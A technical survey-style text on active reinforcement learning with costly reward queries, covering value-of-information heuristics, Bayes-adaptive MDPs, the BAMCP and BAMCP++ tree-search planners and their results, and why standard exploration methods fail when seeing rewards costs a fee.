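In an MDP, the agent also has to decide where to query. Some states and actions are *unavoidable*, meaning that every policy passes through them. Every game of chess includes the opening position, so a reward for reaching it can't affect how anyone should play, and querying it is a waste. An agent that doesn't know the transitions may do best to learn them before querying any rewards.

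All the methods that Krueger and colleagues tried choose actions by *posterior sampling*. Before each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its belief and follows the best policy for it. The methods differ in when they query the reward. The simplest queries it on the first N visits to each state-action pair, which leaves open how to choose N.

In *simulated query rollout*, or SQR, the agent draws environments from its belief, simulates all its episodes in them with each candidate N, and picks the N with the best average result after fees. ASQR, a version that needs less computation, assumes that the agent can learn a state's reward without travelling there. The agent can repeat ASQR before every episode, so that N suits the time left.

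SQR and ASQR use the same N everywhere, so they waste money on unavoidable states. The alternative is to give each state and action its own limit:

N(s, a) = k·E·VOI[R(s, a)] / c

E is again the number of episodes left, and k sets how readily the agent queries. VOI is the expected difference in reward per episode between an informed agent, which knows R(s, a), and an ignorant one, which doesn't. Krueger and colleagues define these two agents in two ways. In *Greedy VOI*, both have the real agent's current beliefs about everything else. In *Omniscient VOI*, both know every other reward.

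Greedy VOI and Omniscient VOI can give very different answers. For the two-stage way of making tables, Greedy VOI assigns zero value to learning about the first stage, because that knowledge alone never justifies a switch. Omniscient VOI is calculated as if the agent already knew the second stage. Half the time that stage earns 1, and there is then an even chance that the first stage does too, which raises earnings from 1.6 to 2. The value is 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.1 per table, so the agent queries. But Omniscient VOI assigns another 0.1 to learning about the second stage, although learning about both stages is worth only 0.1 in total.

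### The MDP experiments

The tests used three small environments with known transitions, query costs of 1 and 10, and 4,096 episodes. The agents began with a standard normal prior over each reward. Two baselines queried an average of up to 25 times per state and action, a figure the researchers had tuned by hand on earlier experiments.

| Environment | Layout | Which heuristics did better |
|---|---|---|
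| Chain | length 10, reward only at the end | ASQR |
| Long-Y | length 10, a long unavoidable stretch before a fork | VOI |
| Grid | 4 × 4, rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal | ASQR |

The VOI methods won on the long-Y because they didn't query the unavoidable states. On the chain they collected more reward than ASQR but spent too much on queries, probably because the experiments set k = 1 in the formula for N(s, a). This allows fees of c·N = E·VOI for each state and action, which is all the agent could expect to gain from knowing the reward perfectly. An agent that used its full allowance would therefore at best break even. Krueger and colleagues suggest a smaller k.

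The VOI methods also made too few of their reward queries early on, when the answers could inform the most later decisions. They estimated the value of information from a single sampled environment, where knowing a reward may make no difference even if it is useful on average across samples. Using more samples would help but require more computation.

On the chain with the higher fee, an agent that never queried did remarkably well. The researchers attribute this to the task's difficulty and a rather optimistic prior over rewards. They warn against treating the results as a rigorous ranking of the methods. Their VOI formula also leaves out the cost of reaching a state to query it, which can be high if the agent gets there only by luck.

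## 2018: the problem as planning over beliefs

The 2016 heuristics estimate the value of seeing a reward, and in 2018 Schulze and Evans showed how to define that value exactly. They treated the agent's belief as part of the state, so a reward query becomes an action that can change that belief. An agent that doesn't know its environment can then plan as if it were in a larger environment whose rules it knows completely. The idea is much older and comes from control engineering.

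### From dual control to Bayes-adaptive MDPs

Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced *dual control*, in which a controller's input both steers a system and provides information about it. Suppose a controller has to bring a room to the right temperature with a heater of unknown strength. Turning up the heater warms the room, and the size of the change shows how strong the heater is. Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that Feldbaum added the unknown quantities to the state and controlled the enlarged system. A controller that plans this way accounts for what it will learn later as well as what it has already learned.

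Klenske and Hennig use a small example to show what can happen without such planning. A controller tries to bring a number x to zero with an input u, and the next value of x is ax + bu plus some noise. The controller knows a, but its belief about b has mean μ and variance σ². If it looks only one step ahead, its best input is

u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²),

where U is a penalty on large inputs. Because σ² is in the denominator, a more uncertain controller acts more timidly. If a, μ, x and U are all 1 and σ² is 98, the input is only −0.01. With a noise variance of 1, the result reduces σ² from 98 to about 97, so the controller stays almost as uncertain and almost as timid. Control engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. An agent that declines to query because it looks only one step ahead gets stuck in much the same way.

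Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step, took the key step for Markov decision processes. According to the history in van Hee (1978), he noticed by 1961 that a problem with unknown transition probabilities is equivalent to one with known probabilities and a larger state. Each new state pairs an original state with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. The agent can't be sure which state comes next, but its belief gives a probability for each one, and Bayes' rule determines what it will believe afterwards. Hinderer published the first systematic proof in 1970, for problems with countably many states and actions.

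Silver (1963) had already studied paying for information in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, an MIT thesis supervised by Ronald Howard. In it, a decision maker can buy observations of a process to learn more about its transition probabilities before deciding whether to use the process. Silver also considered unknown rewards, but in that part he assumed that the transition probabilities were known.

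Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which began as another MIT thesis, studied how to calculate solutions by successive approximation. Van Hee reports that Martin's examples took a lot of computing time even with only two states and two actions. Three decades later, Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* still described the general problem as intractable. Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002) used the name still in use today, *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*.

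### Adapting the model to hidden rewards

The states of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, called *hyperstates*, are pairs (s, b) of an ordinary state and a belief. In the usual version, the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transitions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes how the agent can keep its belief as counts. If the sanding robot's counts for fast sanding are 3 for "the sheet wore out" and 5 for "the sheet stayed fresh", it gives the next sheet a 3/8 chance of wearing out. If that sheet wears out, the first count becomes 4 and the chance becomes 4/9.

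Active reinforcement learning has to drop the assumption that the agent knows the rewards. But this isn't enough on its own. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also describe Bayes-adaptive MDPs with unknown rewards, in which the agent has, for example, a Beta belief about each pass-or-fail reward. An agent in one of these models still sees every reward it earns, so it learns about rewards at every step. Schulze and Evans drop that assumption as well, with two changes to the model:

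- Each ordinary action a becomes two actions, (a, 0) without a query and (a, 1) with one.
- After an action without a query, the agent receives a null reward, written ⊥, and doesn't use it to update its belief.

Bayes' rule requires the robot to ignore the blank. The robot gets a blank because it didn't pay, and would have got one whether the tabletop was good or bad. The blank is equally likely under every possible reward probability, so it is no evidence for any of them. This would change if the finisher gave free warnings about the worst tabletops. Getting no warning would then be mildly good news, and the robot would have to update on it.

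### Deriving the Bellman equation

Let V(s, b) be the highest expected discounted sum of net payoffs that an agent can get from state s with belief b. It has two parts, one for the current step and one for all later steps.

1. The agent chooses an action a and decides whether to query. Its expected net payoff for this step is E_b[r(s, a)] − cq, where E_b means an average under the belief b.
2. The agent reaches a new state s′ with a new belief b′. If it acts as well as possible from then on, it can expect V(s′, b′), which it multiplies by γ because those payoffs start one step later.
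3. Before acting, the agent doesn't know s′ or b′, so it averages over the possibilities. It then picks the pair (a, q) with the highest total.

This gives the *Bellman equation* for active reinforcement learning:

V(s, b) = max over (a, q) of { E_b[r(s, a)] − cq + γ E[V(s′, b′)] }.

The agent forms the new belief b′ by updating b on the transition from s to s′ and, if q = 1, also on the reward r. If the agent has a fixed number of steps, V also depends on how many remain, and is zero when none do.

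Rewards count even when the agent doesn't see them, so the expected reward E_b[r(s, a)] appears in the equation whether or not the agent queries. For example, if a robot has a Beta(2,1) belief about slow sanding, its expected reward for the next slowly sanded tabletop is 2/3, even if no one grades that tabletop.

For a given action, the expected reward is the same with and without a query, so it cancels when the agent compares the two. Querying is better if

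γ × ( E[V(s′, b′) with the query] − E[V(s′, b′) without it] ) > c.

The left-hand side is the value of the information, as in the 1960s formula, except that V assumes the agent will keep making the best choices, including its choices of later queries. This value is never negative, by Good's argument.

### The same problem as a POMDP

We can also set up the same problem as a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the whole state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that the unknown transition and reward probabilities can serve as the hidden part of the state. Let θ stand for all of these probabilities.

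| Part of the POMDP | In active reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Full state | (s, θ), of which the agent sees only s |
| Action | (a, q) |
| Transition | s changes as in the original MDP, while θ stays fixed |
| Observation | s′, together with r if q = 1 or a blank if q = 0 |
| Payoff | r − cq |

This is a special kind of POMDP in which the hidden part, θ, never changes, so a grade from the first day is as informative as one from yesterday. In many other POMDPs, such as tracking a moving target, the hidden part keeps changing and old observations go out of date. A query only replaces the blank with a reward, and doesn't affect s or θ.

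An implementation of this formulation has to keep the payoff separate from the observation. Many reinforcement learning programs pass the payoff to the agent at every step, but here an agent that received r − cq each time could work out r without paying to see it.

### An example with 13 steps

Suppose an agent has a single state and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown action gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent has a Beta(1,1) belief about the probability of getting 1. There are T steps left and no discounting. If the agent never queries, its expected reward is 0.5 per step whichever action it takes.

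Now suppose it tries the unknown action at the first step and pays to see the reward. This costs c but no expected reward, because both actions are worth 0.5. There is an even chance of a good grade, which raises the estimate for the unknown action to 2/3. The agent then takes that action for the other T − 1 steps and expects to gain 1/6 at each. After a bad grade it takes the safe action and gains nothing. The query is therefore worth

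1/2 × 1/6 × (T − 1) = (T − 1)/12.

When T = 13, this equals 1, so querying raises the agent's expected total if c is below 1. At the finisher's fee of 0.3, the expected total rises from 6.5 to 7.2.

A second query leads to these beliefs:

| Grades so far | Probability | Belief | Estimate | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1/2 | Beta(2,1) | 2/3 | unknown |
| → good, good | 1/3 | Beta(3,1) | 3/4 | unknown |
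| → good, bad | 1/6 | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 | tied |
| bad | 1/2 | Beta(1,2) | 1/3 | safe |
| → bad, good | 1/6 | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 | tied |
| → bad, bad | 1/3 | Beta(1,3) | 1/4 | safe |

The second grade can at most produce a tie, which gives the agent no reason to switch, so on its own it is worth nothing, however many steps remain. But after a tie, a third grade moves the estimate to 3/5 or 2/5 with equal probability, so it is worth 1/2 × 1/10 for each of the T − 3 later steps, or (T − 3)/20 in all.

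The Bellman equation takes this into account by working backwards.

1. At a tie, the third query has a net value of (T − 3)/20 − c, if that is positive.
2. After a good first grade, the second query costs c and leads to a tie one time in three. Its net value is 1/3 × ((T − 3)/20 − c) − c, which is positive if c is below (T − 3)/80.
3. After a bad first grade, the agent also gives up 1/6 in expected reward by trying the unknown action again. The second query then pays only if c is below (T − 13)/80.

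With 13 steps, these limits are 0.125 and 0, so an agent facing a fee of 0.3 should stop after one grade, since neither a second query nor a longer series is worth the fee. With 43 steps, the limits are 0.5 and 0.375, so the agent should make a second query whatever the first grade was. After a good grade, it is paying to check an action it already prefers, in case the first success was luck. A one-step rule would stop after one grade even with a million steps left.

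### How fast the beliefs multiply

In this example, twelve grades can form 4,096 sequences but produce only 13 different beliefs, so a computer can solve the problem almost instantly.

With more states and actions, the calculation soon becomes too large. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count up to |S|^t reachable hyperstates after t steps, where |S| is the number of ordinary states, without considering different actions or unknown rewards. In an MDP with two states and two actions, where either state can follow any action, an agent that knows the rewards has 2 × 2 = 4 possible continuations at each step, or about a million histories over ten steps. If the agent can also query for pass-or-fail grades, each action has two possible outcomes without a query and four with one, which gives 12 continuations per step and about 62 billion histories over ten steps.

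Merging histories that have the same counts reduces these numbers. Guez, Silver and Dayan tried merging histories with the same transition counts in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). They found that it improved their planner only marginally, because the search already tended to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths.

Even a belief that consists of two numbers can be hard to plan with. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a controller that chooses an input u and observes θu plus noise, where θ is an unknown constant. The controller's belief about θ has only a mean and a variance P, and each observation reduces the variance to P/(1 + Pu²). An input of zero therefore provides no information about θ, like a step without a query. Even in this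 simple problem, the Bellman equation generally has no explicit solution, and most published solutions are approximate or numerical.

### The promise of Bayes-optimality

A policy that solves the Bellman equation is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total when averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior. Another policy may still do better in a particular environment.

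The 13-step example shows the difference. With a fee of 0.3, the Bayes-optimal agent queries once, then keeps the unknown action after a good grade or takes the safe one after a bad grade. Its expected total depends on the unknown action's true success rate:

| True success rate | Bayes-optimal agent | Always safe, no queries | Best policy if the rate were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.18 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
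| 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.38 | 6.5 | 10.4 |
| average over the prior | 7.2 | 6.5 | 8.125 |

If the unknown action is poor, the agent would have done better never to try it. But the gains when the action is good more than make up for this on average. The last column is an upper bound because, as Guez and colleagues point out, a Bayes-optimal policy can't beat the best policy for a known environment. The two perform equally well if the prior puts all its probability on the true environment.

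A Bayes-optimal agent can also settle on the wrong action permanently. If the true rate is 0.8, the first grade is bad one time in five, and the agent then takes the safe action for the remaining 12 steps. It stops asking for grades because, under its prior, their expected benefit is less than their cost. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a similar gap in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an algorithm by Kolter and Ng comes close to Bayes-optimal performance on all but a limited number of steps but may never find the truly best policy in some MDPs.

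Van Hee suggests thinking of the prior as weights that express how important each possible environment is to the decision maker. A *minimax* policy, which does as well as possible in the worst case, needs no prior, but Van Hee considers its implications odd. The example here shows why. The unknown action might never succeed, so a minimax agent that maximises its guaranteed total would always take the safe one. It would not take one step and pay a small fee to test the unknown action, even if it had a million steps in which to use what it learned.

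### When the prior is wrong

A Bayes-optimal agent still needs a good prior, and a bad one can do lasting damage when the agent must pay to see rewards. Suppose the agent starts the 13-step example with Beta(3,1), as if it had already seen two successes, while the true success rate is 0.2. It estimates the rate at 3/4 and takes the unknown action. Under its belief, perfect information would be worth only 1/64 per later step, or about 0.19 over 12 steps. This is less than the fee of 0.3, so the agent never queries. It expects to earn 9.75 but earns 2.6 on average, while the safe action would have earned 6.5.

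If rewards were free to see, the agent would soon have a chance to correct itself, since the first three attempts all fail about half the time and three failures in a row would be enough to make it switch. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overrates an action usually finds out because it keeps taking the action and seeing the results, but an agent that underrates an action may never find out because it doesn't take it. In active reinforcement learning, both mistakes can last. For example, with a Beta(1,3) prior and a true rate of 0.8, the agent would take the safe action throughout, again without a query, and earn 6.5 instead of a possible 10.4.

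More steps make a query more attractive, so an agent with either of these priors would find one worthwhile if the horizon were long enough. But an agent certain that the unknown action succeeds more than half the time would never query, because no grade could make it switch.

In an MDP, an agent that has stopped querying may start again if it learns from the transitions that it will visit some state more often than it expected. But the transitions won't correct its estimate of the reward there unless its prior links transitions to rewards.

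## 2018: a tree-search planner and how well it did

Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires computing the value of every belief the agent could reach. Schulze and Evans estimated these values by simulation instead. They adapted a planner called BAMCP, which Guez and colleagues had designed for agents that see their rewards for free.

### How BAMCP works

BAMCP is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which chooses an action by simulating many possible futures. The root of the tree is the agent's current situation, and the branches are actions and their possible results. Each node stores the average total reward of the simulations that passed through it. Early simulations spread over the tree, and later ones concentrate on the branches that have done best so far. When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, sees what happens, and starts a new search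 from there.

Before each real step, BAMCP runs thousands of simulations, which work as follows.

1. The planner draws one possible environment from the agent's belief. For the sanding robot, this might be one where fast sanding succeeds 70 per cent of the time and wears out 40 per cent of sheets. The whole simulation takes place in that environment.
2. The simulated agent moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score Q + u√(ln N / n), where Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and u is a constant.
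3. When the simulation reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet, the planner adds a node for it.
4. A simple *rollout policy* chooses the remaining actions, and their total reward gives a first estimate of the new node's value.
5. The planner updates the average at every node along the path, which is called backing up the return.

The second term of the score in step 2 makes the search return to actions it has rarely tried. After 1,000 visits to a node, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 0.83u, and one tried 990 times gets 0.08u. Unlucky early results therefore can't rule out an action permanently, though they can delay its next try for a long time.

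The rollout policy comes from Q-learning on the agent's real experience, with some random choices mixed in. It takes little compute to run and steers simulations towards rewards the agent has already found.

### Why one sample at the root is enough

An agent deep in the tree would know more than it does at the root. Guez and colleagues proved that the planner can account for this without applying Bayes' rule at every node, because the search already sorts the sampled environments among the nodes. This avoids updates that would be slow unless the prior were very simple.

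Suppose the robot has a Beta(1,1) belief about fast sanding and, in many simulations, starts by paying for a grade. The sampled success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simulation with a rate of 0.9 reaches the "good grade" node nine times in ten, and one with a rate of 0.1 reaches it one time in ten. Among the simulations that reach that node, the density of each rate θ is proportional to θ, which is Beta(2,1). Bayes' rule gives the same belief, but the planner does not have to calculate it. The proof requires the simulated agent to choose its actions in the tree without looking at the sampled environment.

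The planner can also save time by drawing only the probabilities that a simulation uses. In the 264-state maze from the tests of Bayesian Q-learning, this made BAMCP 35 times faster. With up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, it collected a reward of 965 there, compared with 818 for a version of the one-step rule.

### What goes wrong when queries have a price

Schulze and Evans adapted BAMCP to active reinforcement learning by having it sample unknown rewards as well as transitions. The search tree branches on the reward only after a query, and each query subtracts c from the return. Rollouts never query, because the rollout policy doesn't learn and so could not use the observed reward.

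The resulting planner queried far too little. In a simulation, the fee is charged immediately, but the benefit comes many steps later, and only if the simulated agent uses what it learned. In the earlier 13-step example, the first query is worth 1 before the fee if the agent takes the better-looking action at all 12 later steps. If the agent takes that action with probability p at each step, the query is worth 2p − 1. With random choices, p is 1/2, so the query is worth nothing and the simulated agent loses the 0.3 fee. The query looks worthwhile only if p is above 0.65.

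BAMCP's rollouts are often close to random because of what Schulze and Evans call a vicious circle. The rollout policy learns only from rewards that the agent has paid to see. The agent pays only if queries raise its reward in simulation, which can't happen until the rollouts use the answers. The rollouts don't learn from simulated answers either. Even if one arm of a simulated bandit succeeds ten times out of ten, the rollout is just as likely to choose the other arm.

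### The two changes in BAMCP++

Schulze and Evans called their improved planner BAMCP++. Its first new feature, *episodic rollouts*, addresses the vicious circle. Each simulation gets its own copy of the Q-learner, which also learns from the rewards that the simulated agent pays to see. If a simulated query shows that an arm is good, the rest of that simulation will tend to choose it. The planner then discards the copy, so what it learned in one sampled environment doesn't affect the next. These rollouts are slower because the copy keeps learning during the simulation.

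The second feature, *delayed tree expansion*, deals with noise. The total of 12 rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, has a standard deviation of about 1.7, much larger than a fee of 0.3. A few unlucky rollouts can therefore make a useful query look bad, and the search then mostly avoids it. BAMCP++ collects several rollouts from a new node before choosing between the actions there. Averaging the totals from 25 rollouts would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.35.

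With unlimited simulations at each step, BAMCP++ converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. The search eventually tries every branch, so the choice of rollout policy no longer affects the result. Guez and colleagues proved this for the original planner, assuming that rewards are bounded, that the planner can sample from the agent's true posterior belief, and that u is large enough. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, any u above 20 is enough, although they used 3 in their experiments.

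The guarantee doesn't specify how many simulations are enough. Guez and colleagues warn that this kind of search can go wrong for a long time if the best plan lies in a part of the tree where rewards are generally low. Plans that start with a query are often in such a part, because they begin with a fee and most of their continuations waste the answer.

### Results on bandits

The first test was the two-armed bandit with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and a query cost of 0.5. The two planners each started with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief about each arm and used 200,000 simulations. Schulze and Evans tuned both planners by grid search and averaged 100 runs for each horizon, up to 40 steps.

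On horizons longer than 15 steps, BAMCP++ usually scored close to an agent that always pulls the better arm but pays for up to three queries. Over 40 steps, such an agent would earn 30.5 after paying for three queries, while an agent that chose randomly and never queried would earn 20. BAMCP scored closer to the random agent. It almost never queried with a horizon of 30 and seldom did with a horizon of 50, although a Bayes-optimal agent would certainly query in the first few steps.

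BAMCP++ did badly at shorter horizons, where the right decision is easy to work out by hand. Under the prior, one success raises an arm's estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, so a first query is worth 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.125 per later step and repays its cost if there are at least 6 steps in all. Even a one-step rule would get this right, yet BAMCP++ still did badly with 12 steps. With 15 steps, the query is worth 1.75, more than three times its cost, but after 100,000 simulations the search still estimated that not querying was better.

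Schulze and Evans explain that most simulated futures that begin with a query turn out badly because a query is worthwhile only if the agent acts flawlessly afterwards. That overstates the requirement, since by the earlier calculation an agent with 15 steps needs to choose the better-looking arm only about 64 per cent of the time. But simulations that are still trying every branch can fall short of even that.

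BAMCP can also fail in this way when there is no fee for seeing rewards. Schulze and Evans tested it on an ordinary problem with two loops of equal length, where the best policy is to go all the way round the left one. The agent knew the rewards but not the transitions. In earlier work, BAMCP had done very well on loops of length 4. With 10,000 simulations, its performance fell rapidly as the loops got longer, until it did no better than a simple Q-learner. Exploring the left loop is worthwhile only if the agent then goes round it many times, and the search rarely simulated that.

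### Results on larger problems

The next tests used two kinds of environment, each with a single choice between two paths. In *Late Fork*, the agent chooses after a stretch it cannot avoid, so only the rewards at the fork are worth querying. In *Early Fork*, the agent chooses first, and every later reward helps determine which path is better.

On a Late Fork with three states and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ earned close to the maximum once it had more than 17 episodes. With 20 episodes, it never queried the unavoidable action before the fork and sometimes queried at the fork, which is the right pattern.

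Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with Q-learners that either queried each state-action pair on its first N visits or used the mind-changing cost heuristic. The tests included longer forks and 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, again with a query cost of 0.5. BAMCP++ ran 200,000 simulations at every step. The table gives average returns.

| Environment | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First N visits |
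|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Late Fork 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
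| Early Fork 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ clearly did best on the random MDPs without making more queries, which suggests that it chose its queries better. It had an advantage there because its prior was the exact distribution that generated the environments. Schulze and Evans tuned BAMCP++ and the first-N rule on those MDPs and kept the same settings for the forks, but they had to retune the mind-changing heuristic for every row because it performed so poorly otherwise.

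With 50 episodes, the simple first-N rule won on all four forks. It queries unavoidable states as readily as useful ones, but a longer run gives it more time to make up for the reward lost on wasted queries. BAMCP++ earned a smaller share of the maximum possible reward, which is 1 per episode on every fork. On Early Fork 5, its share fell from 79 per cent over 30 episodes to 66 per cent over 50. The longer task has ten states and 250 steps, and at each step the planner had to search a much larger tree with the same number of simulations. One run took 50 million simulations in total.

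Schulze and Evans point out that the first-N rule also suited these tests because every reward was 0 or 1, so no action needed vastly more queries than another. If some rewards had a variance of 1 and others a variance of 1,000, a single N would fit badly, though they didn't test this.

These results show why the planner is hard to scale. To find that a query is worthwhile, it has to simulate many steps of sensible choices, enough to recover the fee. A longer horizon makes the query more valuable but also makes its value harder to find by simulation.

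### Later attempts to make the search work

Later planners have tackled parts of this difficulty, mostly on related problems. The closest successor is in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023). Its agent pulls the arms of a bandit and sees which item it gets, but not how much the item is worth. It can spend a step asking one of several teachers which of two items is better, and the teachers differ in query cost and reliability. The tree search uses rollouts that always pull the arm with the highest expected value under the current belief, which worked better than random rollouts.

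The researchers tested the planner on 20 small problems with three arms, three kinds of item and three teachers. It earned more over 1,000 steps than agents that explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps. With higher fees, it asked less often and took longer to find the best arm. On a simulated vaccine trial with five times as many possible states, an agent that vaccinated at random and never bought a test earned slightly more than the planner, but never learned which vaccine was best. The planner's lower earnings don't prove that it made a mistake, since a Bayes-optimal agent can also earn less than a random one. The method is limited to small problems because it divides the possible values and arm probabilities into a grid. The setting also has no states for the agent to move between, so the method doesn't address the long trees that caused BAMCP++ to fail on Early Fork.

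*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) found the same vicious circle in neural networks trained to explore. An untrained network can't make good use of what it discovers, so exploring lowers its total reward and training teaches it to stop exploring. Norman and Clune train one policy to explore and another to exploit, and reward the first for how well the second does afterwards. On a bandit with one known arm that is good but not the best, their method earned a reward of 128, compared with 56 for a standard method that trains a single policy. The agents paid no fee to see rewards, but training separate policies could also help when they do.

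Other researchers have made the tree smaller. *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that know their environment's rules and can pay to learn its current state. In the paper's delivery task, a standard tree-search planner never made a request and left the building without delivering anything. The paper's planner uses the fact that a request removes all uncertainty about the state. Many branches then lead to the same few situations, so it can plan for each one once and reuse the result. With three corridors, a request cost of 0.1 and half a second per action, it scored 2.49 against the standard planner's 0.97. With seven corridors, it did no better than its rivals until the researchers let it improve its value bounds as it planned, which raised its score to 2.14. This method helps less with reward queries because one grade rarely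 removes all uncertainty about the reward, and each further grade leads to more beliefs.

Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, reduce branching by ignoring observations that matter little. At each belief, their method compares the value of planning with and without the next observation, and ignores the observation if doing so loses no more than a fraction κ of the value. They prove a limit on the total loss, but it can be loose. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, the limit over a long horizon is 4, while the most any policy could earn is 20. Observations are free in their problems, so the method only saves computation. If the agent had to pay to see rewards, the method would leave more simulations for the queries that matter, but it could also discard a good query that early simulations undervalued.

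*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) takes the opposite approach in a planner for conversations. It steers the search towards actions that should reduce uncertainty, and adds a bonus for the reduction itself. This could stop a search from dismissing queries too early, but the bonus would also encourage an agent to pay for useless grades on the unavoidable stretch of Late Fork.

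## Why standard exploration methods do not solve it

Most reinforcement learning programs explore with methods that need much less computation than tree search. These methods rely on the fact that, in ordinary problems, trying an action reveals its reward. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the usual bandit setting, in which the learner sees the payoff of the action it takes and of no other. A rule for choosing actions therefore also determines what information the learner gathers. When seeing a reward costs a fee, an agent can take an action a thousand times without paying and learn nothing about its reward.

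### Optimism

An optimistic agent adds a bonus to its estimate of each uncertain reward, then acts as if the raised estimates were true. In *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a common version for bandits, the bonus shrinks as the agent sees more of an action's rewards. The agent either earns good rewards from the action it chooses or sees that they are poor, lowers its estimate and tries something else.

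Suppose the sanding robot's raised figures are 0.95 for fast sanding and 0.9 for slow, and a grade costs 0.3. Fast sanding is worth 0.95 without a query and 0.65 with one, so the robot sands fast and doesn't query. It sees no reward, so its figures stay the same and it makes the same choice for every later tabletop. As Schulze and Evans explain, an optimistic agent treats the raised figures as a known MDP, in which it never has a reason to query.

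A larger bonus doesn't help, because it raises the value of fast sanding by the same amount with and without a query. A bonus that shrank with every attempt, seen or unseen, would be worse. The robot would grow confident about a reward it had never observed. (Optimism has a further problem when some rewards can't be seen at any price.)

### Thompson sampling

In *Thompson sampling*, also called posterior sampling, the agent draws one environment from its belief and acts as if it were the true one. It tries uncertain actions because they look best in some draws. But within any one draw the rewards are fixed and known, so a query costs c and brings no benefit.

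The agent's belief therefore never changes. If it starts with a Beta(1,1) belief about each of two actions, it keeps choosing each one half the time. If the true success rates are 0.8 and 0.2, it loses an average of 0.3 per step, or 300 over 1,000 steps. An optimistic agent would settle on one action and lose either nothing or 600, depending on which action it started with.

Russo and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling misses useful information even without a fee. One of k ordinary actions always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. An extra action gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action, so taking it once identifies the winner. But its reward is never more than 1/2, so it isn't the best action for any value of θ, and Thompson sampling never takes it. With 100 ordinary actions, the agent picks a losing action about 50 times on average before it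 finds the winner, and misses a reward of 1 each time. If it had taken the extra action once, it would have missed less than 1 in total.

A reward query has the same disadvantage, because in every possible environment it leaves the agent c worse off than taking the same action without querying. In Russo and colleagues' example, the agent eventually finds the winning action because ordinary actions reveal their own rewards. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward only when it queries, and since it never queries, it never learns which action is best.

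### Random querying

An agent could query at random, say on one step in ten. It would learn, but it would never stop paying. With a fee of 1 per query, a run of 1,000,000 steps would cost about 100,000, mostly for grades that arrive long after the agent has found the better action. If it instead queried with probability 1/t at step t, it would get too few grades, only about 14 in the whole run.

Spreading queries over time is also wasteful in itself, since the best strategy for a bandit is to make all the queries first and then stop querying. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves this without relying on a prior. The proof takes any strategy and moves its queried steps to the front. For the remaining steps, the agent repeats a single action, chosen at random in proportion to how often the original strategy would have taken it without querying. The new strategy's expected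 regret is no higher than the original's on any bandit.

Q-learning with random exploration fails in both ways. The agent keeps two Q-values for each action, one with a query and one without. It usually takes the option with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random. Its table doesn't record how much the agent knows, so the Q-values include the query fee, c, but not the benefit of seeing the reward. The value with a query settles at c below the value without one, and the agent learns not to query. If it chooses at random on one step in ten, and half of those choices include a query, it still pays for a query on one step in twenty.

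In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) found a flaw in the method of Bellinger and colleagues, whose agents pay to see their state. The method updates the values of measuring and not measuring from the same reward and next state, but subtracts the fee from the value of measuring. It starts with a bias towards measuring, but once the bias wears off, the agent stops measuring, even in environments where measuring is worth the fee.

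### A map without rewards

Standard methods still work for learning the transitions, because the agent observes those without querying. After 1,000 ungraded attempts at fast sanding, the robot could estimate how often it wears out a sheet to within about three percentage points, but it would know no more about the quality of the tabletops than when it started. More generally, an agent can learn the transitions of a whole environment before its first query and still not know which actions are worth taking.

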